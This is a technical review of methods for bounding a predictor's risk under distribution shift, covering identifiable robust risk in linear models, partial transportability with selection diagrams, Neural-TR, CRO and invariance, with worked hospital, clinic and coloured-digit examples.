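We can split the coefficients into $\beta^\star = \beta^{\mathcal S} + \beta^{\perp}$, where $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ lies in the seen directions and $\beta^{\perp}$ is orthogonal to them. The data identify $\beta^{\mathcal S}$, here $(1, 0)$, but do not constrain $\beta^{\perp}$, here $(0, b)$.

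The same result appears in research on instrumental variables. Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, note that if the shifts span $r$ directions, the compatible coefficients form a space of $d - r$ dimensions. A shift in averages adds at most one direction, so environments that differ only in averages must outnumber the inputs to determine the coefficients. A single shifted environment is enough if it adds spread in every direction.

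Biologists often fall far short of this. *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation* (Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus, 2023) gives the example of gut bacteria and disease. There are thousands of bacterial species but far fewer antibiotics, and an antibiotic changes many species at once. The paper shows how to estimate $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ from such an experiment, and how to combine several experiments as if one had applied all the treatments together.

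$\beta^{\mathcal S}$ is easy to misread because seen directions need not line up with individual inputs. Suppose the second hospital's patients had scored 2 higher on both age and the substance. The data would then identify only the sum of the two effects. If the true effects were 1 and −1, the sum would be 0 and $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ would be $(0, 0)$, although both inputs matter. If they were 1 and 0, $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ would be $(0.5, 0.5)$, although the substance has no effect. Ailer and colleagues warn against both misreadings.

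According to Pfister and Peters, the data identify a single coefficient exactly when every compatible $\beta$ gives it the same value. Equivalently, the direction in which only that coefficient's input moves must lie in $\mathcal{S}$. The coefficient on age meets this condition in the original example, but not when both inputs move together.

When real data have no environment without a shift, Kostin and colleagues let the analyst choose any training environment as the reference and measure every shift relative to it. Every test environment must then be the reference plus an independent shift. Adding an independent shift can't reduce variation, so a future hospital whose patients are more alike in age than the reference hospital's would fall outside the robustness set. Kostin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the environment whose inputs vary least.

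### When the robust risk is still a single number

Not knowing $\beta^\star$ does not always matter. The error of a predictor with coefficients $\beta$ is

$$Y - \beta^\top X = (\beta^\star - \beta)^\top A + \big[(\beta^\star - \beta)^\top\eta + \xi\big].$$

The part in square brackets is the predictor's error in the reference environment. It averages zero and is independent of the shift, so when we square the error and take the average, the cross term disappears. The risk is then the reference risk plus the average square of $(\beta^\star - \beta)^\top A$. With the shift bound $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq M_{\text{test}}$, the largest value this can take is

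$$R_{\text{rob}}(\beta) = R(\beta;P_0) + (\beta^\star - \beta)^\top M_{\text{test}}(\beta^\star - \beta).$$

The training data identify the reference risk exactly. The unknown model enters only through the last term, and there only in directions that $M_{\text{test}}$ covers. Three cases follow, which Kostin and colleagues set out in their Proposition 1:

- The training shifts span every direction. The data identify $\beta^\star$, and with it the robust risk under any shift bound.
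- The training shifts miss some directions, but the test shifts stay inside $\mathcal{S}$. The data do not identify $\beta^\star$ but still identify the robust risk.
- The test shifts leave $\mathcal{S}$. The data identify only a set of values for the robust risk.

Anchor regression and DRIG confine themselves to shifts inside $\mathcal{S}$. Suppose that future hospitals differ from the first only in age, by up to 2 points. The robust risk is then

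$$1 + (\beta_1 - 1.5)^2 + (\beta_2 - 0.8)^2 + 4(1 - \beta_1)^2,$$

and $b$ does not appear in it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the seen-shift robust predictor, $(1.1, 0.8)$, with a robust risk of 1.2. Its age coefficient is a compromise between 1.5, which predicts best at the first hospital, and 1, which is safe against any change in age. Its substance coefficient is the least-squares value, because this robustness set never moves the substance. Allowing larger and larger age shifts takes the predictor towards $(1, 0.8)$, which matches the causal coefficients only if $b$ happens to be 0.8.

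When the test shifts leave $\mathcal{S}$, the training data determine neither the best predictor nor its risk. If the substance can also shift by up to 1 unit, the robust risk increases by $(b - \beta_2)^2$. The best substance coefficient is then $(0.8 + b)/2$, halfway between the least-squares value of 0.8 and the true effect $b$. The training data don't determine this coefficient because they don't determine $b$.

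### The largest robust risk the data allow

To calculate the range in this last case, Kostin and colleagues assume that the shift bound splits into a seen part and an unseen part:

$$M_{\text{test}} = \gamma M_{\text{seen}} + \gamma' RR^\top.$$

$M_{\text{seen}}$ covers only directions in $\mathcal{S}$. The columns of $R$ represent the unseen directions in which the inputs may shift after training. They are unit vectors at right angles to $\mathcal{S}$ and to one another. $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ set the squared sizes of the seen and unseen shifts, respectively. In the hospital example, $M_{\text{seen}}$ has an entry of 1 for age and zeros elsewhere, and $R$ is the substance direction. With $\gamma = 4$ and $\gamma' = 1$, age may shift by 2 or the substance by 1.

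The robust risk becomes

$$R(\beta;P_0) + \gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S} - \beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S} - \beta) + \gamma'\,\|R^\top(\beta^{\perp} - \beta)\|^2.$$

We can replace $\beta^\star$ by $\beta^{\mathcal S}$ in the middle term because $M_{\text{seen}}$ is zero along the unseen directions. Only the last term is unknown. It is the squared gap between the true effects and the predictor's coefficients in the unseen directions, and nothing so far limits its size.

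The analyst therefore has to state a number $C$ and assume that the length of $\beta^\star$, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients, is at most $C$. The data already account for the length of the seen part, which leaves at most

$$C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^{\mathcal S}\|^2}$$

for the unseen part. The gap is largest when $\beta^{\perp}$ has this full length and points the opposite way from the predictor's own coefficients in the unseen directions. The largest robust risk compatible with the training data is then

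$$R(\beta;P_0) + \gamma(\beta^{\mathcal S} - \beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S} - \beta) + \gamma'\big(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top\beta\|\big)^2.$$

Kostin and colleagues call this the worst-case robust risk. In their 2024 slides, they call it the identifiable robust risk and name its three parts the reference risk, the invariance term and the non-identifiability term.

The lower end of the range comes from making the gap as small as possible. If the predictor's coefficients in the unseen directions have length $C_{\ker}$ or less, the true effects could match them exactly, making the last term zero. If they are longer, the smallest possible last term is $\gamma'(\|R^\top\beta\| - C_{\ker})^2$. Every value between the two ends is also possible, because we can move $\beta^{\perp}$ gradually from one extreme to the other without changing the training data, so the identified set is an interval.

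Suppose an analyst sets $C^2 = 2$. The effect of age uses up 1 of this, so $C_{\ker} = 1$ and $b$ lies between −1 and 1. The table shows the calculation for three predictors, and its last column repeats it with $C^2 = 5$, so $b$ lies between −2 and 2.

| Predictor | Reference risk | Seen term | Unseen term, $C^2=2$ | Robust risk, $C^2=2$ | Robust risk, $C^2=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares at the first hospital (1.5, 0.8) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 to 3.24 | 2 to 5.24 | 2 to 9.84 |
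| Seen-shift robust predictor (1.1, 0.8) | 1.16 | 0.04 | 0 to 3.24 | 1.2 to 4.44 | 1.2 to 9.04 |
| Ignores the substance (1.1, 0) | 1.80 | 0.04 | 0 to 1 | 1.84 to 2.84 | 1.84 to 5.84 |

The predictor that ignores the substance still has a range, because the substance may affect patients whether or not the predictor uses it. If the substance does delay recovery, a drug that raises it will cause delays that this predictor misses.

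For the other two predictors, the lower end corresponds to $b = 0.8$, where the whole observed association is causal, and the upper end to $b = -1$. In the model with $b = -1$, each unit of the substance shortens recovery by a day, but the hidden causes that go with it lengthen recovery by 1.8 days, leaving the net 0.8 days seen in the records. The records fit this model as well as any other, so a doctor who finds it far-fetched would have to rule it out on medical grounds.

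The unseen term grows with the square of the shift. If the drug could move the substance by 2 units, as the health authority originally required, $\gamma'$ would be 4 and the seen-shift robust predictor's range would be 1.2 to 14.16.

### The bound on the coefficients comes from the analyst

The last two columns of the table use the same training records. Their upper ends differ only because the analyst assumed a different limit $C$ on the size of the effects in each column. Without any such limit, the upper ends would be infinite.

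Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that the practitioner chooses $C$ in advance, making it large enough that it very likely exceeds the true length. In an experiment on gene activity, they skip $C$ and set $C_{\ker}$ to 1 directly. Training data can show that a choice of $C$ is too small, since $C$ must be at least the length of $\beta^{\mathcal S}$, but not that it is large enough. For example, a value of 0.9 would contradict the hospitals' records, which put the effect of age at 1.

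The bound also depends on the units in which the substance is measured. If a laboratory starts recording it in units half as large, every patient's reading doubles and the effect per unit falls to $b/2$. With $C^2 = 2$ unchanged, the new coefficient must lie between −1 and 1, so $b$ can now lie between −2 and 2. The seen-shift robust predictor's upper end rises from 4.44 to 9.04, even though the patients are the same. Anyone who quotes a value of $C$ should therefore give its units.

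The second problem is that all the coefficients share one allowance. If the comparison between hospitals had shown an effect of 1.4 days per point of age, $C_{\ker}$ would have been 0.2, limiting $b$ to between −0.2 and 0.2. But a larger effect of age is not evidence that the substance has a smaller effect. An analyst who knows something about the substance can avoid both problems by bounding $b$ directly and taking the largest and smallest robust risks over that interval.

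Ailer and colleagues instead estimate the length of $\beta^\star$ from data, using observations made without any treatment. They then use the same square-root formula to bound the error in coefficients that their experiments leave undetermined. Their estimation method, by Janzing and others, assumes that the confounding has a particular form. Loosely, the same hidden sources of noise must affect the inputs and the outcome, mixed at random and independently for each. Their simulated data satisfy this by construction. Some assumption is needed because models with the same training data can have coefficients of different lengths. In the hospital example, the length is 1 when $b = 0$ and about 1.41 when $b = 1$.

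Pfister and Peters replace the bound with sparsity, the assumption that most of the coefficients are zero. They look for the compatible $\beta$ with the fewest non-zero entries. Suppose there are three inputs and two shifted environments. In one, inputs 1 and 2 both rise by 1, and in the other, inputs 2 and 3 do. If the outcome rises by 1 in each, the compatible coefficients are $(1-s,\, s,\, 1-s)$ for any number $s$. Only $(0, 1, 0)$ has a single non-zero entry, so sparsity identifies all three coefficients from two shifts.

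The coefficients $(1, 0, 1)$ would have produced the same data, but only because the effects of inputs 1 and 3 are exactly equal. Pfister and Peters prove that such coincidences have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution. They also assume that the shifts move the true causes in at least as many independent directions as there are causes. If the substance is a cause, the two hospitals don't meet this condition, because there are two causes and only one direction. The sparsest compatible model in the hospital example is $b = 0$ whatever the truth is. Using it would mean assuming that the substance has no effect, and would reduce the seen-shift robust predictor's range of 1.2 to 4.44 to a single value of 1.84.

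### Shifts that combine seen and unseen directions

The worst-case formula requires a shift bound with separate seen and unseen parts. Real shifts may not separate so neatly. For example, future hospitals with older patients might also use more of the drug. An authority that expects this could write

$$M_{\text{test}} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the 1.5 allows age and the substance to rise together.

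The general expression for the robust risk in terms of $\beta^\star$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ still holds, and we can maximise it directly because there is only one unknown. For the predictor $(1.1, 0.8)$, the largest value is 4.98, again at $b = -1$, compared with 4.44 when the bound has no off-diagonal entries. The risk is 0.54 higher because the predictor overstates the effects of both inputs, so its two errors add up when age and the substance rise together.

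Kostin and colleagues suggest splitting such a matrix by projecting it onto the seen and unseen directions. They keep only the directions, and $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ set the sizes. The user must choose these sizes carefully, because $\gamma = 4$ and $\gamma' = 1$ would give 4.44 again. Dropping the off-diagonal entries and doubling the rest is safe, because the new bound always covers the original one. It can be very cautious, and here it gives 7.72.

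The formula also uses one shift size, $\gamma'$, for every unseen direction. If the expected shifts differ in size, setting $\gamma'$ to the largest gives an upper limit that is valid but may be loose.

### What invariance identifies without linearity

Everything above assumes linear effects and additive shifts. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* notes about DRIG that one can minimise an objective derived from the linear model over a broader class of predictors, but that this does not by itself extend the guarantee.

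A different approach drops linearity and looks for invariant sets of inputs. A set is invariant if the distribution of the outcome, given the inputs in it, is the same in every environment. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that, under certain conditions, these are exactly the sets that contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its direct or indirect effects. Adding an unrelated variable to the direct causes gives another invariant set, so invariance identifies the direct causes only as the smallest such set.

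The theorem and the linear model both assume that no environment changes how the outcome responds to its causes. But the theorem also requires the noise terms of different variables to be independent, which rules out hidden causes like those in the hospital example. There, a patient with an age score of 2 and an average blood level has an expected delay of 3 days at one hospital and 2 at the other, so the set of both inputs isn't invariant. Neither is age alone, the substance alone or the empty set. A search for invariant sets would find none, whereas the linear model still gives the correct effect of age because its restrictive form allows it to tolerate hidden causes.

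Patel separates two further conditions that earlier work often combined into a general demand for diverse environments. First, the environments must reveal every set that includes an effect of the outcome, for instance by changing how each effect arises. Otherwise, an effect can be mistaken for a cause. Second, they must reveal every set that omits a direct cause, which usually means shifting each cause separately. Otherwise, the smallest invariant set may be too small. Shifting a cause may not be enough if the outcome levels off, because one large shift can push the outcome onto a plateau where the other causes no longer affect it.

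Patel tested the theorem on eight simulated systems, each with eight inputs, three of them direct causes. With a sample size of 1,000, the test accepted the true set of causes every time and rejected every smaller subset of those causes that Patel checked. It also accepted every set that added one unrelated variable to the true causes, as the theorem predicts. In a separate experiment, Patel gradually removed the shifts in the causes. The overlap between reported and true causes (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.41 to 0.03 because the more cautious version of the method reported almost no causes.

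These results support the theorem more than its use on real data. Patel designed the simulated systems to meet the conditions, but testing for invariance was still difficult. Two natural tests, meant to reject the true set 5% of the time, rejected it 49% and 100% of the time in one set of trials. The test Patel adopted rejected it in 6% to 9% of trials.

Unseen shifts remain a problem even when there are no hidden causes. Suppose frailty and inflammation play no part in the hospitals, and only age shifts. Age alone is then an invariant set, and so is age together with the substance, whether the substance delays recovery or is a by-product of slow recovery. Invariance therefore can't be used to distinguish these two accounts. But a drug that raises the substance would leave a predictor based on both inputs accurate if the substance delays recovery, and make it inaccurate if the substance is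 a by-product.

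## Bounding the risk from a causal diagram

Someone planning to use a classifier in a new hospital may know which parts of the system could differ there but not by how much. For example, a doctor might say that the new hospital prescribes differently but that its patients respond to treatment in the same way. This isn't enough to write down a shift bound $M_{\text{test}}$, which requires sizes and directions. Jalaldoust and colleagues turn such knowledge into an upper limit on the classifier's error with a method they call partial transportability.

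In this line of research, environments are called domains. The training data come from source domains, and the classifier is used in a target domain, from which there are no training data. Outcomes are categorical, such as slow or quick recovery. The risk of a classifier $h$ is its error rate in the target domain, $R_{P^*}(h) = P^*(Y \neq h(X))$, where $P^*$ is the target distribution.

### Stating which mechanisms may differ

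A structural causal model specifies how to generate data. Each observed variable has a mechanism, which consists of a function and the distribution of some unobserved inputs. The function computes the variable's value from its direct causes and those unobserved inputs. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly.

The model's causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and a double-headed arrow between any two variables that share an unobserved cause. In the hospital example, age and the substance each have an arrow to recovery, and a double-headed arrow joins the substance and recovery because inflammation may affect both. The diagram contains no numbers, so it is consistent with effects of any strength, including zero.

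The domain discrepancy set lists the variables whose mechanisms might differ between a source and the target. The third hospital's drug changes the mechanism that sets the level of the substance, so its discrepancy set relative to the first hospital contains the substance. Leaving a variable out of the set assumes that its function and the distribution of its unobserved inputs are the same in both domains. If the third hospital's patients were also more inflamed, the set would have to include recovery too, because inflammation is an unobserved input to recovery.

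A selection diagram combines this information by adding one node per source to the causal diagram, with arrows from each node to all the variables in that source's discrepancy set.

### An upper limit for every compatible model

Many combinations of source and target models can have the same selection diagram and reproduce the source distributions exactly. The risk of $h$ is partially transportable if we can compute a number $q_{\max}$ from the source distributions and the diagram such that

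$$R_{P^*}(h) \le q_{\max}$$

for all of these combinations. An error rate never exceeds 1, so 1 always qualifies. The goal is to find the smallest number that does, which makes the bound tight.

The bound is easy to calculate if only the mechanism that generates the inputs may differ between source and target, and the inputs share no hidden cause with the outcome. The classifier's error rate for each kind of patient is then the same in both, and only the target's mix of patients is unknown. If the classifier misclassifies 5% of young patients and 12% of old ones, the worst target has only old patients and the tight bound is 12%.

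### The bow example

Hidden causes make the calculation harder. Jalaldoust and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two yes-or-no variables, which they leave unnamed. To give them a medical meaning, let $X = 1$ mean that a patient takes a tablet and $Y = 1$ that the patient recovers slowly. The tablet may affect recovery, and something unrecorded, such as the severity of the illness, may affect both whether the patient takes it and how quickly they recover. The diagram therefore has a straight arrow from $X$ to $Y$ and a curved double-headed arrow between them, which together look like a bow.

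Two clinics supply records:

- Clinic A's patients respond to the tablet as the target's patients do, but A may prescribe it differently. Its discrepancy set is $\{X\}$.
- Clinic B prescribes as the target does, but its patients may respond differently. Its discrepancy set is $\{Y\}$.

The classifier predicts quick recovery for patients who take the tablet and slow recovery for everyone else. With the example's probabilities, it misclassifies 9.5% of patients at A and 5.5% at B, although the paper reports 11% and 6%.

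To bound its error at the target, we start by sorting patients into response types. However complicated the hidden causes are, each patient would recover either slowly or quickly with the tablet, and either slowly or quickly without it. This gives four types: always quick, always slow, helped by the tablet, and harmed by it. Each patient also either takes the tablet or doesn't, so there are eight combinations. A canonical model is a list of probabilities for these eight. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl used this reduction in 1997 to study trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment.

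Next, the canonical models for the two clinics must reproduce the clinics' records. A record narrows a patient's type to two possibilities:

| Record at clinic A | Share of patients | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet, quick recovery | 72.25% | always quick, helped |
| Tablet, slow recovery | 4.75% | always slow, harmed |
| No tablet, quick recovery | 4.75% | always quick, harmed |
| No tablet, slow recovery | 18.25% | always slow, helped |

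We then impose equality constraints for the shared mechanisms. The four types must be as common at the target as at clinic A, and 14% of patients must take the tablet, as at clinic B. But nothing determines which types of patient take the tablet at the target, because the hidden cause can link prescribing to type in any way.

Finally, we maximise the classifier's error. Write $p^A$, $p^B$ and $p^*$ for the three canonical models, $r_X$ for whether a patient takes the tablet and $r_Y$ for the patient's type. The classifier is wrong exactly when $Y = X$, so the problem is

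$$\max_{p^A,\,p^B,\,p^*} \; p^*(Y = X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p^*(r_Y) = p^A(r_Y), \quad p^*(r_X) = p^B(r_X),$$

with $p^A$ and $p^B$ also matching the records. Every expression is a sum of unknown probabilities, which makes this a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves exactly.

This problem can be solved by hand. Suppose the tablet helps nobody, and that 72.25% of patients are always quick, 18.25% are always slow and 9.5% are harmed by it. This agrees with clinic A's records if A gives the tablet mostly to patients who would recover quickly anyway. Now suppose the target gives it only to patients who are always slow. The classifier is wrong about all 14% who take the tablet. It is also wrong about the always-quick and harmed patients, who don't take the tablet and recover quickly. It is right only about the remaining 4.25%, who are always slow and don't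 take the tablet, so its error is 95.75%.

No compatible target gives the classifier a higher error. At clinic A, 18.25% of patients recovered slowly without the tablet, so each of them is either always slow or helped by it. The classifier can be wrong about such patients only if they take the tablet, and only 14% of the target's patients do, so it must be right about at least 4.25% of the target's patients.

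The bound is tight because the programme covers exactly the models that fit the diagram and the records. Any structural causal model with this diagram, whatever its hidden causes, sorts patients into the same eight combinations, and each solution of the programme is itself a model that fits both the diagram and the records. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove the same for any diagram whose variables take finitely many values.

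The smallest possible error is zero, so the data and the diagram only bound the error between 0 and 95.75%. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) describes one compatible target where 34% of the patients who take the tablet recover slowly, compared with 6% at clinic A, even though patients respond to the tablet in the same way in both places. The classifier's error on that target is 9.5%. Nothing in the two clinics' records distinguishes it from the target where the error is 95.75%.

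### Neural-TR: fixing what transports and searching the rest

Canonical models quickly become too large to use. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause has four response types, but with ten such causes it has $2^{1024}$. The problem may also become nonlinear, because a larger diagram can require multiplying unknown probabilities.

Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore replace the list of types with neural causal models. These use a neural network for each variable's function and random numbers for the unobserved inputs. If two domains share a mechanism, their models share that network's weights. The algorithm, Neural-TR, works as follows:

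1. Drop every variable that affects neither the outcome nor the inputs the classifier uses.
2. Divide the remaining variables into groups, so that variables connected by double-headed arrows are in the same group.
3. If some source shares all of a group's mechanisms with the target, learn that group's behaviour from the source's data and keep it fixed. Any suitable generative model will do, including one that somebody has already trained.
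4. Build neural causal models of the other groups in every domain, and adjust their weights to maximise

$$R_{P(\cdot;\,\theta^*)}(h) + \Lambda \sum_i \log L_i(\theta^i).$$

The first term is the classifier's error in the candidate target, and $L_i$ is the probability of source $i$'s data under the model of that source. A large $\Lambda$ stops the search from raising the error with models that don't fit the data.

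The theorems guarantee that the result is a tight upper bound as the source samples grow without limit, if the diagram is right, the networks are flexible enough and the search finds the true maximum. Gradient methods, which improve the weights in small steps, aren't guaranteed to find that maximum. If the search stops short of it, the resulting error is too low and the classifier looks safer than it is.

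### Causal Robust Optimization

Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) trains a classifier using Neural-TR, which evaluates a given classifier. CRO starts with any classifier, uses Neural-TR to find the target domain where that classifier does worst, and generates data from this domain. It then fits a new classifier to minimize the maximum error over all the domains generated so far, and repeats the process. It stops when the newest worst domain raises this maximum by less than a chosen tolerance.

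The refitting step applies group DRO to generated domains instead of the training groups. This matters because a compatible target may be nothing like a mixture of the sources. In the bow example, clinic A gives tablets mainly to patients who recover quickly, while the worst target gives them only to patients who recover slowly.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that CRO stops after finitely many rounds when the variables take finitely many values. With enough data, the final classifier's worst-case risk is then within the tolerance of the lowest achievable. The proof assumes that Neural-TR finds the true worst domain every time. It also gives no upper limit on the number of rounds, each of which needs a new search and a new fit.

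### Three classifiers with different worst cases

In one of their simulations, the outcome $Y$ depends on whether the number of 1s among ten binary inputs, $C$, is odd or even. A hidden factor reverses the outcome in 20% of cases. Another input, $W$, records whether the outcome was reversed, with occasional mistakes. The last input, $Z$, copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. The mechanisms of $C$ and $W$ may differ between domains, while those of $Y$ and $Z$ are the same everywhere.

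The table gives the errors that Jalaldoust and colleagues report for three classifiers. The last column is the exact maximum, worked out from the equations.

| Classifier uses | Source 1 | Source 2 | Example target | Worst case found by Neural-TR | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% | about 90% | 100% |
| $C$ only | 20% | 20% | 20% | about 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% | about 5% | 10% |

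The first classifier uses $W$ to correct for reversals, so its only errors come from mistakes in $W$. These mistakes are rare in the sources, but in the example target, $W$ is no better than chance. In the worst compatible domain, $W$ is always wrong, so the classifier is always wrong too.

The second classifier uses only the causes of the outcome, as the causal predictor does in the linear setting. Its error is always 20%, because it misses every reversal.

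The third classifier uses an effect of the outcome, which many invariance methods would avoid. It can be wrong only when $Z$ copies $W$, which happens 10% of the time. Its risk is not point-identified, but its largest possible value is half the second classifier's risk. A classifier whose risk is known only within a range can therefore be a better choice than one whose risk is known exactly, if the whole range is lower.

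### Search results can be too low

Two of the searches in the table did not reach the maximum. The gap is much larger in the bow example, where Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 0.18 but the linear programme with their printed probabilities gives 0.9575. Either the search stopped far too early or the experiment used numbers other than those printed.

They also describe a Bayesian method that draws random models that fit the data and takes the largest error among them as the bound. Its results roughly agreed with Neural-TR's, but this is weak support because ten thousand random draws can easily miss an extreme case, so both methods may underestimate the worst-case error.

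If the search finds a domain whose models fit the source data well, that domain is good evidence of danger because it shows a specific way for the classifier to fail. Failing to find a worse domain is much weaker evidence of safety. When a problem is small enough for a linear programme, it is better to solve it exactly.

CRO chose the classifier based on $Z$ in the simulation and the original classifier in the bow example. Exact calculation confirms that no fixed rule has a lower worst-case error there than the original classifier's 95.75%. However, always predicting slow recovery has the same worst-case error, and tossing a coin reduces it to 50%.

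Jalaldoust and colleagues also simulated predicting Alzheimer's disease in a hospital with no records, where the mechanism for blood pressure might differ. In the worst case, classifiers that used blood pressure did no better than chance, while one based on a symptom of the disease did better. In a simulation of smoking and lung cancer, where the mechanism for smoking might differ, all three predictors had a worst-case squared error of about 0.4, so the choice of inputs made little difference.

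### Coloured digits

In the best-known test of the method, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit in an image is at least five. The experimenters colour each image red or green. Red goes with a label of "five or more" in 90% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other. In the target domain, colour may be related to the label in any way, but the labelling and the way digits look stay the same.

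Jalaldoust and colleagues trained classifiers with several methods and used Neural-TR to find their worst-case errors:

| Method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.65 |
| Classifier trained on greyscale images | 0.25 |
| CRO | about 0.25 |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which a single classifier is best in every source domain. Here its error was above 0.5, the error from guessing. The standard version of this task deliberately mislabels a quarter of the images, so a classifier using only a digit's shape can achieve an error of about 0.25 at best.

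CRO needed three rounds. The first worst domain linked green almost perfectly to "five or more", and the next classifier learned to rely on colour. The second worst domain reversed the link, which brought that classifier's error close to 1. A classifier fitted to both domains gained nothing from colour and had to use shape.

In this problem, we can also find the worst domain without a neural search. Write $\varepsilon(c,y)$ for the classifier's error rate on images with colour $c$ and label $y$. The sources contain every combination, so these four rates are identified, and the tight bound is

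$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_c \varepsilon(c,y).$$

In the worst domain, every image has the colour on which the classifier errs more often for that image's label. Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time when colour and label agree as they usually do in the sources, and 90% of the time when they don't. Its error is 18% in the first source, but the bound is 90%.

Jalaldoust and colleagues warn that these results do not compare training methods fairly, because only CRO had the selection diagram. The diagram in effect marks colour as unreliable, and the other methods cannot use that information. The errors are also higher than in published benchmarks, which test on one held-out domain instead of constructing the worst domain for each classifier. The experimenters knew the diagram because they had coloured the digits themselves, so the experiment shows how much correct causal knowledge can help,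 but not how often people have such knowledge about real images.

### Mechanisms or magnitudes

The diagram and the linear model of Kostin and colleagues require different knowledge:

| | Selection diagram | Linear model with a shift bound |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Named mechanisms, in any way | Inputs, by a limited amount in each direction |
| What causes what | The analyst draws it | No diagram needed |
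| Form of the effects | Any | Linear, and the same everywhere |
| Changes to the outcome's mechanism | Allowed if listed | Not allowed |
| Extra limit on unknown effects | None for error rates | The analyst chooses $C$ |
| Calculation | Linear programme if small, otherwise a search | Formula |

A selection diagram can't show that a change will be small. If the target's doctors prescribe almost exactly as clinic A's do, $X$ still has to go into the discrepancy set, and the risk bound is the same as if they prescribed completely differently. In the linear model, this information goes into the shift bound.

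The diagram, however, can combine different parts of different sources. In the bow example, the response types came from clinic A and the prescribing rate from clinic B. The linear model cannot represent a source where patients respond differently.

Error rates can't exceed 1, so bounding them from a diagram doesn't require a limit like $C$, but the bound may be close to 1, as in the bow example. A diagram alone may give no finite bound for an outcome without a ceiling, such as days to recovery. It gives none in the original hospital example, where it puts no limit on the substance's effect.

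An analyst can add numerical assumptions to a diagram. For example, a doctor who is sure that the tablet never harms anyone can remove the harmed type from the linear programme, which lowers the bound from 95.75% to 91%. The drop is small mainly because the target's doctors might give the tablet to very different patients. Knowing how they decide would tighten the bound more.

### When the diagram is wrong

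Everything in this approach depends on the diagram, and a single missing arrow can change the result completely. Suppose an analyst leaves out the double-headed arrow in the bow example, assuming that no hidden cause affects both prescribing and recovery. Patients with and without the tablet at the target should then recover as they do at clinic A, and the classifier's error is

$$0.86 \times 0.207 + 0.14 \times 0.062 \approx 0.186.$$

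The range of 0 to 95.75% has become a single figure. Both diagrams fit both clinics' records perfectly, so no one could detect the mistake from the data. A search that never made prescribing depend strongly on the hidden cause would also give a result near this figure, which may explain the reported 0.18.

An incomplete discrepancy set is just as dangerous. In the simulation with three classifiers, an analyst who left $W$ out of the set would conclude that the first classifier keeps its low error in the target, but it is wrong there about half the time.

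Adding arrows or enlarging a discrepancy set is safer because it only allows more models, so it cannot lower the bound. An analyst who is unsure whether a hidden cause exists should therefore include it. But a diagram with every possible arrow usually gives a bound too high to be useful.

As with a shift bound, inputs from the target can expose some mistakes. If 40% of the target's patients take the tablet, its doctors don't prescribe the way clinic B's do. But inputs alone can't show whether the target's patients respond the way clinic A's do.

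Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that needing a diagram restricts their method to a narrow class of problems, and that text and images are hard to describe causally. They suggest working with partly known diagrams in future. In *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (2024), Jalaldoust and Bareinboim had already shown that certain invariances in the source data can replace the diagram when those data determine the prediction rule exactly. Their 2025 paper instead replaces it with a small amount of labelled target data.

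### Choosing actions as well as predictions

The same bounds can guide decisions in a bandit problem, where someone repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns from the reward each time, as when a clinic tries different treatments. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) uses records from other places so that the learner starts with some information. Its motivating example is a clinic in Boston with data from Houston, where unrecorded factors such as diet and exercise may be distributed differently.

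Park and Lee's method uses a selection diagram and the source data to calculate lower and upper limits on each action's average reward in the target. If one treatment's upper limit is 0.4 and another's lower limit is 0.5, the clinic never needs to try the first. The limits also restrict how much the algorithm explores the remaining actions. Park and Lee prove that the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and that more informative source data reduce this loss.

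Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, correct some of the graphical statements, algorithms and proofs in this work. They separately cover problems where the analyst knows only a class of diagrams that fit the observational data equally well. Their guarantee holds only if the limits from the source data are valid. If the diagram is wrong, the algorithm may discard the best treatment at the start and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake.

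## Choosing a predictor when only a range is known

A health authority that knows only a range for each predictor's robust risk still has to pick a predictor. The choice is easy if one range lies wholly below the others, but usually the ranges overlap and the authority needs a decision rule. It can minimise the worst-case robust risk, the largest regret, or the average risk under a prior (a probability distribution over the models compatible with the data). In the hospital example, these rules don't all lead to the same predictor.

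### Rankings that the data leave open

Suppose, as before, that age may shift by up to 2 or the substance by up to 1, and that the substance's effect $b$ lies between −1 and 1. The best coefficient for age is then 1.1 whatever $b$ is, so the authority only has to choose the weight $w$ on the substance. The earlier formula for the robust risk becomes

$$1.2 + (w-0.8)^2 + (b-w)^2.$$

The seen-shift robust predictor has $w = 0.8$, and a predictor that ignores the substance has $w = 0$. Switching from the first to the second changes the robust risk by $1.6b$, so ignoring the substance is worse if the substance delays recovery ($b > 0$) and better if it speeds recovery up ($b < 0$). The training data don't determine the sign of $b$, so they don't determine which predictor is better.

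Economists face the same difficulty when they compare policies. *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* (Kasy, 2016) shows that partly identified treatment effects give only a partial ranking of the policies that assign treatments. How much of the ranking the data determine depends on the assumptions, the feasible policies and the value the policymaker places on gains to different people.

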